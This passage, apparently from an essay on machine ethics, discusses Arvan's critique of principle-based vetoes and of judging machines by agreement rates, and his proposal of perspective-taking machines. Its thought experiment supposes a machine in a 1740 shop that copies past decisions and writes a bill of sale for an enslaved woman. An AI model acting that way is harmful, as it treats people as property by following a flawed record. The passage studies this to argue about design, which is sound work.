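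A short list of principles might work better as a veto than as a complete moral code. The designers could forbid the machine to copy any decision that treats a person as property, and let it copy the rest of the record. This veto would have kept the machine from writing the bill of sale. But Arvan points out that even words like "person" and "innocent" have no agreed strict meaning, so the machine would still need a way to interpret the veto. And a designer who thought to include it in 1740 would already have agreed with Woolman.

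Arvan also objects to judging machines by how often they agree with people, as Anderson and Anderson did with GenEth, because a machine that agrees with us 99 per cent of the time is unacceptable if it does something horrendous the other 1 per cent. If the shop's machine had served every customer honestly but written one bill of sale for an enslaved person each year, it would still have agreed even with Woolman almost all the time.

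Arvan's own solution is to give machines something like the human ability to imagine different pasts and futures from other people's points of view. He thinks they would then look for interpretations within a range that the moral community publicly negotiates and renegotiates. Such a machine could change its views as the community did, without waiting for matching cases to build up. But its designers would first have to decide who belongs to the moral community. The negotiation in Woolman's shop would have gone very differently if the woman his employer was selling had taken part.
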